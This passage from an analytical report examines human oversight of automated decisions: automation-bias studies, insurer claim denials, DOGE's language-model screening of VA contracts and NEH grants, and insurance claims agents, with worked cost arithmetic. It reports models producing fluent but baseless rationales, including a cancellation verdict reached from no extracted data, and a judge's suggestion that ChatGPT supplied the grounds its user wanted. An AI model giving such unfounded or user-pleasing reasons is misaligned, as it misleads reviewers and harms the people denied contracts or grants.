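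She also pointed out that operators lose skills they no longer practise, yet need more skill than before when the machine fails, because the cases left to them are the abnormal ones. If the computer weighs more information than a person can follow, and does it faster, the person cannot check each step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A medical director in this position may find a forecast of 17 days plausible without being able to say why this patient should not have 25.

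The operators Bainbridge described had to act in real time, but an insurer can delay a denial letter while a doctor reads the file. Its doctors are short of time because the insurer has arranged the work that way. Bainbridge's argument about attention applies more directly, because a doctor who has approved 500 correct recommendations has little reason to expect an error in the next one.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) tested the general argument quantitatively by combining 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better and had less work while the machine functioned properly, but when it failed, they performed worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The harm seemed most likely when the machine went from analysing information to selecting an action.

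In insurance, software that finds the relevant scan and sets it beside the coverage rule is on the analysis side of that line, while software that returns "refuse" has crossed it. The evidence is only suggestive for insurers, because none of the experiments concerned insurance claims. Many of the automated systems in them also failed suddenly, whereas a wrong recommendation to deny a claim looks like any other recommendation.

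*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial, closer to medical review, with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course in AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who saw only correct advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

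If the whole unadjusted gap came from the three faulty cases, scores on those cases fell by about 23 points. Medical knowledge and a warning about AI were not enough to protect the doctors from the faulty advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the faulty advice left them worse off than no advice. The advice was also wrong in three of the six cases, a far higher error rate than an office would tolerate.

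In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a labelling task and varied, among other things, whether participants who flagged an error also had to correct it. Those who had to correct errors were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An insurer that requires a written justification only when a doctor overrules the software similarly makes disagreeing take more effort than agreeing. The study also found that people sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it, but attitudes were not assigned at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of this.

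### The checking rule with an imperfect reviewer

The checking rule from the cheque readers can include these failures. If an error has probability p and cost L, and the reviewer catches a share r of errors, a check that costs c pays when:

p × r × L > c, or p > c ÷ (r × L)

If a check still costs $2 and an error $100, but the reviewer catches only 60 per cent of errors, the threshold above which a check is worth paying for rises from an error rate of 2 per cent to 3.3 per cent (2 ÷ 60). If the reviewer catches only 10 per cent, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, and if the reviewer catches nothing, no check is worth paying for.

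In the example of 1,000 cheques, clerks checked the 300 riskiest, which contained 36 expected errors, and the total cost was $900. At r = 0.6 they should still check the same 300, but they miss about 14 of the 36 errors, and the total cost rises to $2,340. This is still less than the $3,900 cost of checking nothing, but about half of the saving is lost.

Reviewers can also change a correct answer into a wrong one. If they do this in 1 per cent of correct cases, and each such change also costs $100, the threshold rises again, from 3.3 to 4.9 per cent.

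When a health insurer applies the rule, L could measure the insurer's loss or the patient's. Suppose Cigna wrongly denies $350 claims, 5 per cent of patients appeal, all of them win, and each appeal costs Cigna $300 to handle. In 95 cases out of 100 it keeps the $350, and in the other five it pays the claim and the $300. On average it gains $317.50 from each wrong denial, leaving aside lawsuits, fines and lost customers. An insurer that counts only its own costs would therefore never pay for a check that finds wrongful denials, however cheap the check. The same error costs the patient $350, or much more if the denial stops the treatment. The rule justifies human review only if L includes the patient's loss, and regulators may have to make insurers count it.

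### What an effective review would take

Review time is the easiest condition to verify. If a doctor needed five minutes to read each file, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 78 doctors. Cigna's managers measured time to see how fast each doctor cleared cases. The same records could trigger an alert when a doctor signs denials faster than anyone could read the files.

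The reviewer also needs evidence unfiltered by the software. The outside doctor in van Terheyden's case had his medical record, while a medical director signing a PxDx batch had a mismatch between two codes. Showing the record next to the recommendation helps, but the recommendation may still influence what the doctor notices. Having doctors write down their own judgement before seeing the software's answer is slower but safer.

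Doctors need the authority to disagree with the algorithm in practice as well as in their job descriptions. If UnitedHealth enforced a goal of staying within 1 per cent of the forecast, as STAT reported, it would be punishing doctors for using their judgement. WISeR's clinicians work for companies that earn money from refusals. EFF argues, in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, that "having a human in the loop is probably not enough" unless the person has the time to evaluate a request and the authority to override the AI.

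Finally, someone has to measure how often reviewers disagree with the software and whether they are right. A disagreement rate of 1 per cent could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers are not reading the cases. To tell which, an insurer could give a random sample of 500 cases to other doctors who do not see the software's recommendation. If their decisions differ from the software's in 60 cases and the signing doctors disagreed with it in only five of the same 500, the signing doctors are probably approving many errors, even allowing for honest differences of medical opinion. The insurer could also add cases with known errors to the ordinary queue and count how many the doctors catch, to estimate r directly. CMS already audits the WISeR companies' decisions, and it could have its auditors judge each case before they learn what the company decided.

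## US contract and grant cuts: a language model reads and classifies

Cigna's PxDx compared one code with another, but in 2025 the US government gave language models the text of contracts and grant descriptions and used their answers to list which ones to cancel. Both projects came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created that January to cut federal spending and which Elon Musk ran at the time. The first looked for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could do without. The second looked for humanities grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a loose term for efforts to treat people fairly and include groups that have faced exclusion.

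### A script for 76,000 contracts

The VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and it pays private companies for services that range from internet connections to the upkeep of medical equipment. In February 2025 an executive order gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA had about 76,000 contracts. Reading them at 20 minutes each would have taken about 25,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for nearly 160 people.

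The job went to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who had founded an e-commerce company and had no experience in government or health care. He started on 17 March. He finished the first version of a script the next day, using AI to write some of the code, ProPublica reported that June.

The script cut off each contract after 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 words. It first sent this text to an OpenAI model with instructions to extract the contract number, the total value and other details. It then sent the text again and asked the model to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel, and to give a reason. Lavingia put the contracts marked munchable at the top of a list and gave it to VA staff.

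ProPublica obtained the code and showed it to specialists in AI and government purchasing. The 10,000-character limit puzzled them, because OpenAI's models can accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for. The model receives a little over three pages of a 60-page contract with 3,000 characters per page, and the opening pages of these contracts contain only sparse summary information. The prompt included an instruction to flag contracts related to DEI, but the model flagged very few, probably because such details seldom appear in the first 10,000 characters.

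The most conspicuous error came in the first pass, which valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total. Some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the model had picked an unrelated number from the page, and in others the file was an outdated version of the contract. ProPublica does not trace the repeated figure to a single cause, although it looks like a systematic error. The government publishes contract values in a database called USASpending, so an ordinary script could have looked them up without the model. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the amounts.

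The second pass distinguished "direct patient care", which the model was to spare, from nearly everything else. Some form of that phrase appears in almost every reason the model generated. It flagged internet service for VA offices as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care", an accurate description that would also apply to electricity. It also flagged part of the VA's own purchasing system.

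Other parts of the prompt required information that no contract contains. The model had to judge whether a price was reasonable without knowing what the government normally pays. It also had to decide whether VA employees could do the work, and the prompt listed tasks that the VA could supposedly bring in-house easily. More than 500 contracts ended up on the list because the model decided that VA employees could do the work. At the time, the VA had a hiring freeze and the administration wanted to cut about 80,000 of its staff.

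Lavingia revised the prompt as he went along. ProPublica found that every clarification about past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one group of changes probably followed a complaint from a DOGE colleague that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. Corrections of this kind can only make the list longer. To find both missed and wrongly flagged contracts, he would have needed a sample that VA specialists had already sorted into contracts to keep and to cancel.

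### The ceiling-lift contract

One contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients at VA medical centres, including three sites in Maryland. The first pass returned "not found" for every field. The second pass still classified the contract as munchable. Its reason began, "Without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support", and continued with the assumption that the contract was for administrative or similar services. The contract describes the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients".

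A plain if-then rule would have caught this case. The SIM-swap script described earlier passes a request to a clerk if a field is empty. Lavingia's script could similarly have sent any contract with no extracted details to a person rather than to the second pass. Instead, the model filled the gap with an assumption that favoured cancellation, so the missing information counted against the contractor, much as silence counted against benefit recipients under Robodebt.

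It isn't clear whether the sentence about safety came after the 10,000th character. If it did, a model that received the whole contract could have used it, but even then the model would have had to decide whether servicing a lift is direct patient care. A nurse who needs a lift to turn a patient safely would probably think so, while an accountant might put lifts in the same category as boilers. The prompt mentioned "critical" medical equipment without specifying which equipment that was.

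### What is known about the VA's review

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia said the VA terminated none of them without human review, and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told ProPublica that decisions followed "multilevel reviews" by employees, including the specialists responsible for each contract, senior leaders and contracting officials. He also said the cancellations would not harm veterans' care and would free billions of dollars for it.

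The totals partly support this defence. By June 2025 the VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and Democratic members of the Senate committee that oversees it counted 655. Even if all of these were on the munchable list, the VA had cancelled no more than about a third of the contracts the model flagged. So staff had not simply cancelled every contract on the list, at least not yet.

ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts that had been on the list. They included contracts to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research and to analyze blood samples for a VA study. Being on the list does not prove that the model caused the cancellations, since the VA was reviewing all its contracts and may have cancelled some of these anyway.

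Judging how well the staff chose is harder. Someone who works with ceiling lifts could correct the model's mistake in a minute if the VA asked them and listened. Employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, one employee had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each defence to 255 characters. Those conditions may have changed by the time staff received his list. The lists of cancelled contracts that the VA sent to Congress left out dozens and contained significant errors, so outsiders could not tell how often staff had overruled the model or why.

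In late March, Lavingia published the script, with Musk's approval, for other agencies to use and the public to inspect. Contractors soon wrote to ask him why they were losing work or how to avoid it. Outsiders could now find the script's faults, but contractors could also see what the model would read. A company could put the words "direct patient care" on its first page without changing its work for the VA.

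### "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, books, archives and teaching. In early April 2025, the holders of more than 1,400 NEH grants, together worth over $100 million, received cancellation letters. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, later used emails, spreadsheets and testimony to reconstruct how the grants were chosen. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes three rounds of sorting.

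Executive orders from January 2025 required agencies to end spending on DEI, "environmental justice" and "gender ideology" as far as the law allowed. NEH employees made the first list by going through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rating each one high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection with these subjects.

Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked together for DOGE, were in their twenties and had never worked in government or managed grants. Fox ran a keyword search of the grant descriptions for terms such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted the grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He admitted that these labels were subjective. The search was crude rule-based automation, but anyone could see why a grant had matched, because the word was in the description.

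Fox then used ChatGPT to find more grants to terminate among those the employees had rated N/A. He submitted each grant's description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told ChatGPT to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. He did not supply the grant applications or the outside experts' assessments. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had not read the applications either.

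The prompt did not define DEI, and Fox conceded that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. DEI might cover a university's hiring policy, a book arguing for equal treatment, or any book about a minority. The words "at all" made the question even broader. Thomas Jefferson's papers, for example, relate to DEI in some way because he owned slaves and wrote about equality, yet the project to publish them was among the few that DOGE kept.

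The table gives four of the answers that McMahon discusses.

| Project | Reason ChatGPT gave | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A history of how plastics companies changed city building codes | The industry "influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics" | The reason has no connection with DEI |
| Recovering damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses | The project offers insight into "Jewish thought" | It treats a religious subject as a policy |
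| Putting African-American newspapers from California online | It preserves "underrepresented voices" | This is accurate, but whether it amounts to DEI depends on the definition |
| Digitising old medical books with movable flaps | It was "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts" | The missing feature was a way to show the flaps on a screen |

ChatGPT also answered yes for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority, and for several projects about Jewish women in the Holocaust. The answer about plastics is more than 170 characters long, although the prompt set a limit of 120.

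Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the employees' ratings to produce the final lists. According to McMahon, DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists "to cancel" and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, mostly archives such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. The cancellation rate was therefore about 97 per cent. This figure does not measure how often ChatGPT answered yes, because a grant could reach the list by any of the three routes. Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh also made clear that they wanted to remove grants that merely did not fit the new administration's priorities.

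### An agency head without a veto

By law, the NEH's chair decides on its grants after advice from a council of humanities experts. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, received the lists with a column headed "DEI Rationale". Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the entries. When lawyers later showed him examples, he agreed that several made no sense, and he testified that he did not consider AI suitable for choosing which grants to terminate.

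McDonald had noticed a problem at the time, and on 1 April he asked Fox to spare every grant whose rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. In the same email he wrote, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. Fox then sent the cancellation letters from an email account outside the NEH, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

Doctors at Cigna could reject the software's result but reportedly spent about a second on each case. McDonald had read enough to object, but his objection changed nothing. Experiments on reviewers mostly measure whether people notice an error, which was not the obstacle in McDonald's case.

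The recipients had even less chance to correct a mistake. The standard letter that McMahon reproduces refers to the agency's priorities and the President's agenda, but not to ChatGPT's reason. The historian of plastics could not reply that building codes have nothing to do with DEI, because the letter did not show that anyone had connected the two. Some recipients had arranged their work around the money. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor with a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft, says the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job.

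The use of ChatGPT became public only through a lawsuit. Scholarly societies, an authors' association and individual grant holders sued in May 2025. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned the prompt. After McMahon ordered it to search properly, it handed over about 3,700 more. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the plaintiffs also accused McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh of discussing government business on the messaging app Signal without keeping the messages. ChatGPT's answers survived because Fox had put them in a spreadsheet.

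### The ruling of May 2026

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial because she found that the essential facts were not in dispute. She ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters. The order does not force the government to pay the grants at once, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026).

The government argued, among other things, that ChatGPT, not the government, had sorted the grants by viewpoint. In a passage quoted by SDNY Blog, Judge McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." She wrote that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and chosen the criterion, and nobody had carried out a "meaningful review" of the reasons ChatGPT gave.

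DOGE chose the criterion in the sense that Fox made a connection with DEI the test, although he left DEI undefined and delegated its meaning to software. By McMahon's reasoning, delegating that part did not make him or the government any less responsible for the result.

The three grounds of the ruling would mostly stand if Fox had not used ChatGPT. The first is that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel NEH grants. Congress had given that power to the agency's chair, and the executive orders gave DOGE only an advisory role. Fox would have lacked the authority even if he had read every application carefully. The government argued that McDonald had made the final decisions, and McDonald testified to this, but McMahon found that McDonald's emails contradicted it.

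The second ground is freedom of speech. The government may decide what it says, but NEH grants pay for the work of private scholars, and the government may not withdraw the money because it dislikes their viewpoint. McMahon had already found this claim likely to succeed when she granted a temporary order in July 2025, before the court knew about the use of ChatGPT. A more accurate classifier would not have helped the government on this ground, because it would have spared the grant for the history of plastics but picked out the disfavoured viewpoints more precisely.

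Third, the ruling found that the government had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The government had sorted grants by characteristics such as race, sex and religion without a rational link to a legitimate purpose, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. ChatGPT's answers mattered more for this ground, as evidence of how the sorting worked, although Fox's list of keywords also supported the finding.

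McMahon did not rule on a claim that would have tested the method more directly. American courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem. Applying a prompt with an undefined term to a short summary is an obvious candidate for such a challenge. But recent Supreme Court orders have made it uncertain whether an ordinary federal court can hear these claims about cancelled grants, and McMahon did not need to decide that question. Her ruling therefore does not establish that an agency acts unlawfully whenever it uses a language model to classify grants.

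The government appealed on 6 July 2026 to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. The appeal was pending in late August. In the meantime McMahon had ordered that 2.5 per cent of the grant money be kept back in case the plaintiffs' lawyers were entitled to a share. The government had also argued that the whole dispute was about contracts and belonged in a specialised court, the Court of Federal Claims. If the appeals judges agree, they could reverse the ruling without considering ChatGPT at all. (The scholarly societies have a separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, as ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* explains.)

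### Which faults a newer model could fix

Both projects used tools available in early 2025, and the VA's was already old. A current model would probably eliminate some of their faults, but others have little to do with the model.

| Fault | Where it occurred | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw only part of the text | The first 10,000 characters of each VA contract; short summaries of NEH grants | A model that can accept the full document, and someone to supply it |
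| It extracted wrong values | $34 million for about 1,100 contracts | Better reading, or a lookup in the public database |
| It reached a verdict without information | The ceiling-lift contract | A rule that sends such cases to a person |
| The criterion had no definition | "Direct patient care" and DEI | A definition, tested on real cases |
| The document did not contain the facts | Whether VA staff could do the work; whether a price was normal | Staffing and price records, or a person who knows |
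| The people deciding had no authority | NEH grants | A decision by the official whom the law names |

A newer model could help most with the first two faults. It could read a whole contract and would be less likely to confuse the contract's value with another number. General models still make that mistake in long documents, as the tests after the cheque readers showed, so the database remains the safer source for a contract's value.

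A more capable model helps less when the criterion is undefined, because there may be no agreed answer to find. If two NEH officials each classified the same 100 grants as DEI or not and disagreed about 30, any answer on those 30 would contradict one of them. Even the best possible model would therefore match the officials only 85 per cent of the time on average. They would have to agree on what counts as DEI before anyone could measure the model's accuracy.

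A strong model might notice the ambiguity and ask which meaning its user intended, or choose a sensible definition and state it. That might have saved the grant on the history of plastics. But an answer that must begin with "Yes" or "No" and stay under 120 characters leaves little room for a question. If the model chooses the definition, it also sets the policy, since a narrow definition of DEI might have led to a few dozen cancelled grants and a broad one to more than a thousand. Nobody had written down what ChatGPT should count as DEI, whereas Robodebt's officials had at least written down their rule.

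Even a perfect reading of a contract would supply very little of the information needed to decide whether the VA could do the work in-house. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies the government's use of AI, told ProPublica that such decisions require a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and available staff. An AI agent with access to the VA's personnel records could check whether a hospital employs a technician who can service ceiling lifts, but it would be a different system from Lavingia's, and somebody would have to identify which records it needed.

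### What a written reason can tell a reviewer

Both systems attached a reason to every answer. The reasons read as if someone had thought the matter through, but the two cases give several grounds for doubting that they show how the model reached its decision.

A language model generates text in order, and each new piece depends on what comes before it. Fox's prompt required the answer first and the explanation second, so ChatGPT had already written "Yes." when it produced the words about plastics and city officials. Those words were a plausible continuation of the answer and could not have influenced it. Putting the explanation first would allow it to affect the answer, but it still might not include everything that influenced the answer.

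The ceiling-lift contract shows that a model can produce a fluent reason from almost no information. The first pass had found no number, value or other details, yet the reason is as grammatical and official in tone as the one for the internet service, where the model at least had information about what the VA was buying. The quality of the prose therefore does not help a reviewer tell an informed answer from a guess.

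McMahon also thought it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and had supplied them. This is plausible but untested. A model with no tendency to please its user might have given the same answers because of the breadth of "at all" and the lack of a definition.

With a keyword search, the stated reason for a flag is also its cause. If the software flags a grant because the description contains "tribal", deleting that word removes the flag, unless another keyword also matches. A tester could try a similar experiment with a language model by replacing "Jewish thought" with "religious thought" in the description of the ancient texts and running the prompt again. If the answer is still yes, the reference to Jewish thought was not necessary for that answer, even if the model's explanation cites it. The tester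 would need to run each version several times.

The reasons are still useful as claims to check against the document. Reading them led McDonald to object to some of the cancellations, and at his deposition he could say that the reason given for the flap book project misdescribed it. The reason given for the newspaper project was accurate, but he disagreed with the definition of DEI that it relied on. To tell these two kinds of mistake apart, a reviewer needs the original project description and some idea of what the criterion means.

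Outsiders can still try such experiments on the NEH grants because, according to ACLS, the spreadsheet of DOGE's review is public. They may be unable to reproduce Fox's results exactly, since OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times since March 2025.

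## Insurance claims agents: where the savings arise

The script that reviewed the VA's contracts called a language model twice for each one. Insurers now link more steps. Their software checks a customer's cover, looks for fraud and calculates a payment before any employee sees the claim. More than 40 per cent of the AI tools released in 2026 by 30 insurers automate several steps of a process, according to Evident, which tracks the industry's use of AI. The insurers report much shorter waits for customers. The savings are harder to establish and depend heavily on how much checking people still do.

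### Seven agents and a fridge of spoiled food

Storms in Australia often cut off the electricity, and home contents insurance usually covers the food that spoils. In July 2025 the German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo, a system of seven AI agents, to handle these claims up to A$500. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imaginary customer, Laura, who loses A$250 worth of food in a 20-hour power cut and claims online. The last column of the table adds mistakes that each agent could make, none of which Allianz has reported.

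| Agent | Task | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Starts the process and receives the results | Leaves out a check |
| Cyber | Oversees data security | Lets another agent see data it does not need |
| Coverage | Checks that the policy covers spoiled food | Overlooks an exclusion |
| Weather | Confirms that a weather event matches the claim | Misses a storm that affected only a few streets |
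| Fraud | Looks for signs of fraud | Flags an honest customer |
| Payout | Works out the amount | Ignores an excess the customer must pay |
| Audit | Reviews the process and summarises the agents' decisions | Leaves a doubt out of the summary |

Less than five minutes after Laura files her claim, the summary reaches a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. "By design, payout decisions are never automated," says Maria Janssen of Allianz Services. On the ten-level scale, this is level 5, where software acts only if a person approves.

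A reviewer checks every claim before any payment, a safeguard that Robodebt's recipients lacked. But the reviewer starts from a summary that one of the agents wrote. If the weather agent missed Laura's storm, the summary may show only that no event matched, and the reviewer would have to check the outage records to find the error. Allianz does not say how often reviewers do this.

Allianz's software for pet insurance claims in Germany extracts the details from a vet's invoice, checks them against the policy and passes uncertain cases to a person. In 2025 it handled 49.7 per cent of claims with no human involvement, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. The company's promise that a person decides every payout therefore applies to Nemo, but not to all its claims systems.

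### Days are not hours of work

Allianz reports that Nemo cut the time to process and settle a claim by 80 per cent, but its accounts give different starting points. In the account of Laura's claim, a simple claim "could take four days or more". In the later account, which also covers pet insurance, the usual time for claims under A$500 fell from around seven days to less than one. An 80 per cent cut would have left almost a day and a half, so the figures do not quite match. In April 2026, announcing an award for Nemo, Allianz Australia (2026) wrote more cautiously that the system had been "piloted" and "has the potential" to reduce the time.

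All these results come from the company. It has not published the number of claims, the share it refused, the share of refusals that were wrong or how often reviewers disagreed with the agents. It says that experienced handlers receive possible refusals and that managers' dashboards compare the AI's output with the outcome of each claim. That comparison would be of little use if reviewers approve whatever the summary recommends, because the two would agree even when both were wrong.

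The reported time is how long the customer waits, not how long an employee works on the claim. Food claims used to wait because staff were busy with damaged houses. Allianz doesn't say how long staff spent on each claim before or how long they spend now, but suppose, with invented times, that a clerk needed 15 minutes to handle one and now needs three to review it. On 10,000 claims a year, the insurer would save 2,000 hours, little more than one full-time post. The larger benefit may be that staff can handle many small claims after a storm without neglecting the big ones. Thomas Baach, a manager at Allianz Technology, similarly describes the benefit as freeing capacity for "the big stuff".

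### Allianz Partners and 1,800 jobs

The labour savings look larger at Allianz Partners, the group's travel insurance and assistance company. Its American branch had spent ten years expanding its use of software robots like those at O2. In 2024 it began replacing them with AI that can pay certain claims automatically, but "only humans deny claims" (Allianz Partners, 2024). WISeR divides approvals and refusals in the same way.

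This division makes sense for an insurer's costs as well as for its customers. If a human check costs $3 and a wrongly paid claim costs $250, then under the rule from the cheque readers the insurer should pay without a check whenever the chance of error is below 1.2 per cent. A wrongly refused claim costs the insurer much less, as the health insurers showed, so it has little financial reason to check refusals. The reason to check them has to come from its promise of a human review.

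According to company figures in Travel Weekly's *AI is shortening Allianz's insurance claims process*, the average claim now takes four days instead of 19, and the company processes 71 per cent of claims within 12 hours. If both figures describe the same claims, the other 29 per cent must take about 13 days on average. These slower claims probably include most of the complicated cases and most of the refusals.

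PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports a larger fall, "from days to minutes", a claim it takes from a World Economic Forum article. This is hard to reconcile with an average of four days unless it refers only to the automated part of the process or to the simplest claims.

In July 2026 the company's chief executive, Tomas Kunzmann, announced that it would cut between 1,500 and 1,800 jobs in Europe, or 7 to 8 per cent of a workforce of more than 22,000. He expected to make the cuts through severance agreements, early retirement and similar offers. Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026) reports that the company gave AI as a reason. A plan to cut jobs is stronger evidence of savings than a press release about faster service, because it shows that managers expect them, but it does not show that the remaining staff can handle the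 work.

In *Allianz Partners transforms claims, targeting €300M in profit uplift*, Otera, which supplies AI agents to Allianz Partners, advertises a target of €300 million in extra profit. It says that agents for claims and invoices went live in Britain and the German-speaking countries within two and a half months, and that the company skipped the usual trial stage. Assuming each job cut saves €60,000 a year, cutting 1,800 jobs would save €108 million a year, a little over a third of the target. The rest would have to come from further cuts, new business or smaller payments on claims.

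### Swiss Re looks for money people missed

At Swiss Re, another large insurer, most of the reported gain comes from the claims themselves. Its corporate insurance business receives more than 40,000 claims a year, and a single loss, such as a fire at a power substation, can produce thousands of documents. A tool called ClaimsGenAI sorts the documents and scans them for signs of fraud and for evidence that someone else should pay, such as a contractor repairing the substation. A specialist team then decides whether to pursue the money.

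In its first year, from mid-2024, the tool produced over 1,000 alerts about possible irregularities and found hundreds of recovery opportunities that claims handlers had missed, according to Swiss Re's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims*. Swiss Re says it turned a "significant share" of the suspicious cases into savings but gives no number.

Such a tool can pay for itself even if it gives people more work. Suppose an expert's review costs $200 for each of 1,000 alerts, and one alert in 20 saves $20,000. The insurer spends $200,000 and saves $1 million, although 950 of the alerts save nothing. If the tool misses a recovery, the insurer is no worse off than before. But if the expert believes a false fraud alert, the client loses a valid payment and the insurer records a saving. Swiss Re's figures would be more informative if they included how many of the suspected claims turned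 out to be valid.

### The price of checking a chain

Errors accumulate over linked steps as they do over the fields of a document. If each of n steps succeeds with probability s, and the steps are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is sⁿ. (The same multiplication applies when an agent must handle one case correctly several times in a row, a common test for customer-service agents.)

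An office can check every step or only the final result. Take a claim with five steps. Checking one step costs $2, and redoing a step costs $3. A single check at the end costs $3, but if it finds an error, a clerk redoes the whole claim for $15. Assume for now that the checks find every error, that redone work is always right and that the software costs nothing to run. The average costs per claim are then:

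checking each step = 5 × $2 + 5 × (1 − s) × $3

one final check = $3 + (1 − s⁵) × $15

| Success rate per step | Claims with all five steps right | Check each step | One final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | $10.30 | $4.44 |
| 95% | 77% | $10.75 | $6.39 |
| 90% | 59% | $11.50 | $9.14 |
| 80% | 33% | $13.00 | $13.08 |
| 70% | 17% | $14.50 | $15.48 |

A clerk who does all five steps by hand costs $15. At a success rate of 98 per cent, automation saves 70 per cent of this cost if the office checks only the final result, but 31 per cent if it checks every step. More than half of the possible saving comes from skipping the intermediate checks. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the two ways of checking cost about the same, and at 70 per cent, automation with a single final check is more expensive than the clerk.

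The assumption that a final check finds every error is the weakest, especially if the reviewer reads a summary. Suppose the final check catches half of the faulty claims, while checks on individual steps catch 90 per cent of errors. At a success rate of 98 per cent, the single check is still cheaper if a missed error costs less than about $170. That may suit small food claims, but it would not suit a claim for a burnt-down house. Even a wrongly refused $250 claim would exceed that limit if the insurer counted the customer's loss.

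The steps of a real claim are also unlikely to be independent. If Laura typed the wrong date, the coverage and weather agents could both make errors as a result. For a given success rate per step, shared causes concentrate the errors in fewer claims, so more claims are completely right than the formula predicts. But shared causes also make agreement among the agents less reassuring, because they may all have relied on the same mistake.

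The economists Mert Demirer, John Horton and their co-authors have developed a theory of such chains. In their model, a job is a sequence of steps, and a person can give several neighbouring steps to AI and check only the output of the last. The usual advice, to give each step to whoever does it best, can then raise the cost of the whole job. Suppose the AI in the example gets four steps right 98 per cent of the time but the middle one only 90 per cent of the time, while a clerk would always get that step right, for $3. Using the clerk splits the AI's work into two pairs of steps, which must be checked separately. If checking each pair costs $2 and redoing a faulty one costs $6, the average claim costs $7.48, compared with $5.55 if the AI does all five steps. The clerk is cheaper only if the AI's success rate on the middle step falls below about 76 per cent.

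The order of the steps also matters, because five suitable steps can share one check if they come in a row, but not if they are scattered among steps that need a person. The theory also predicts that gains from better AI will be uneven. In the table, raising the success rate from 80 to 90 per cent lowers the cost of a chain with one final check by 39 cents per percentage point, and raising it from 90 to 98 per cent lowers the cost by 59 cents per point. If the office checks every step, each point saves 15 cents over both ranges. An office that benefits little from one model may therefore benefit much more from the next without changing anything else, provided it is willing to stop checking the steps in between.

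### The queue moves to the reviewer

Nemo's agents finish in under five minutes, but customers still wait for hours or up to a day. Nearly all of that wait comes after the agents finish, so making them twice as fast would save Laura about two and a half minutes.

Suppose a storm produces 3,000 food claims and the insurer has 20 clerks working eight hours a day. At 15 minutes a claim, the clerks need 4.7 days to clear the queue. If the agents prepare the claims and each review takes three minutes, the clerks can finish within a day, similar to the reduction Allianz reports. But if the clerks still open the customer's form, look up the outage and check the policy, a review might take 12 minutes. Clearing the queue would then take 3.75 days, so paying for seven agents would save the insurer about one day.

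An obvious way for an office in this position to go faster is to let reviewers look less closely. This can happen without anyone ordering it. A manager who sets a target for the customer's wait also sets one for the review, because the review is the only slow part left. Cutting staff adds similar pressure to shorten the review, since ten clerks instead of 20, spending three minutes on each review, take almost two days to clear the same queue.

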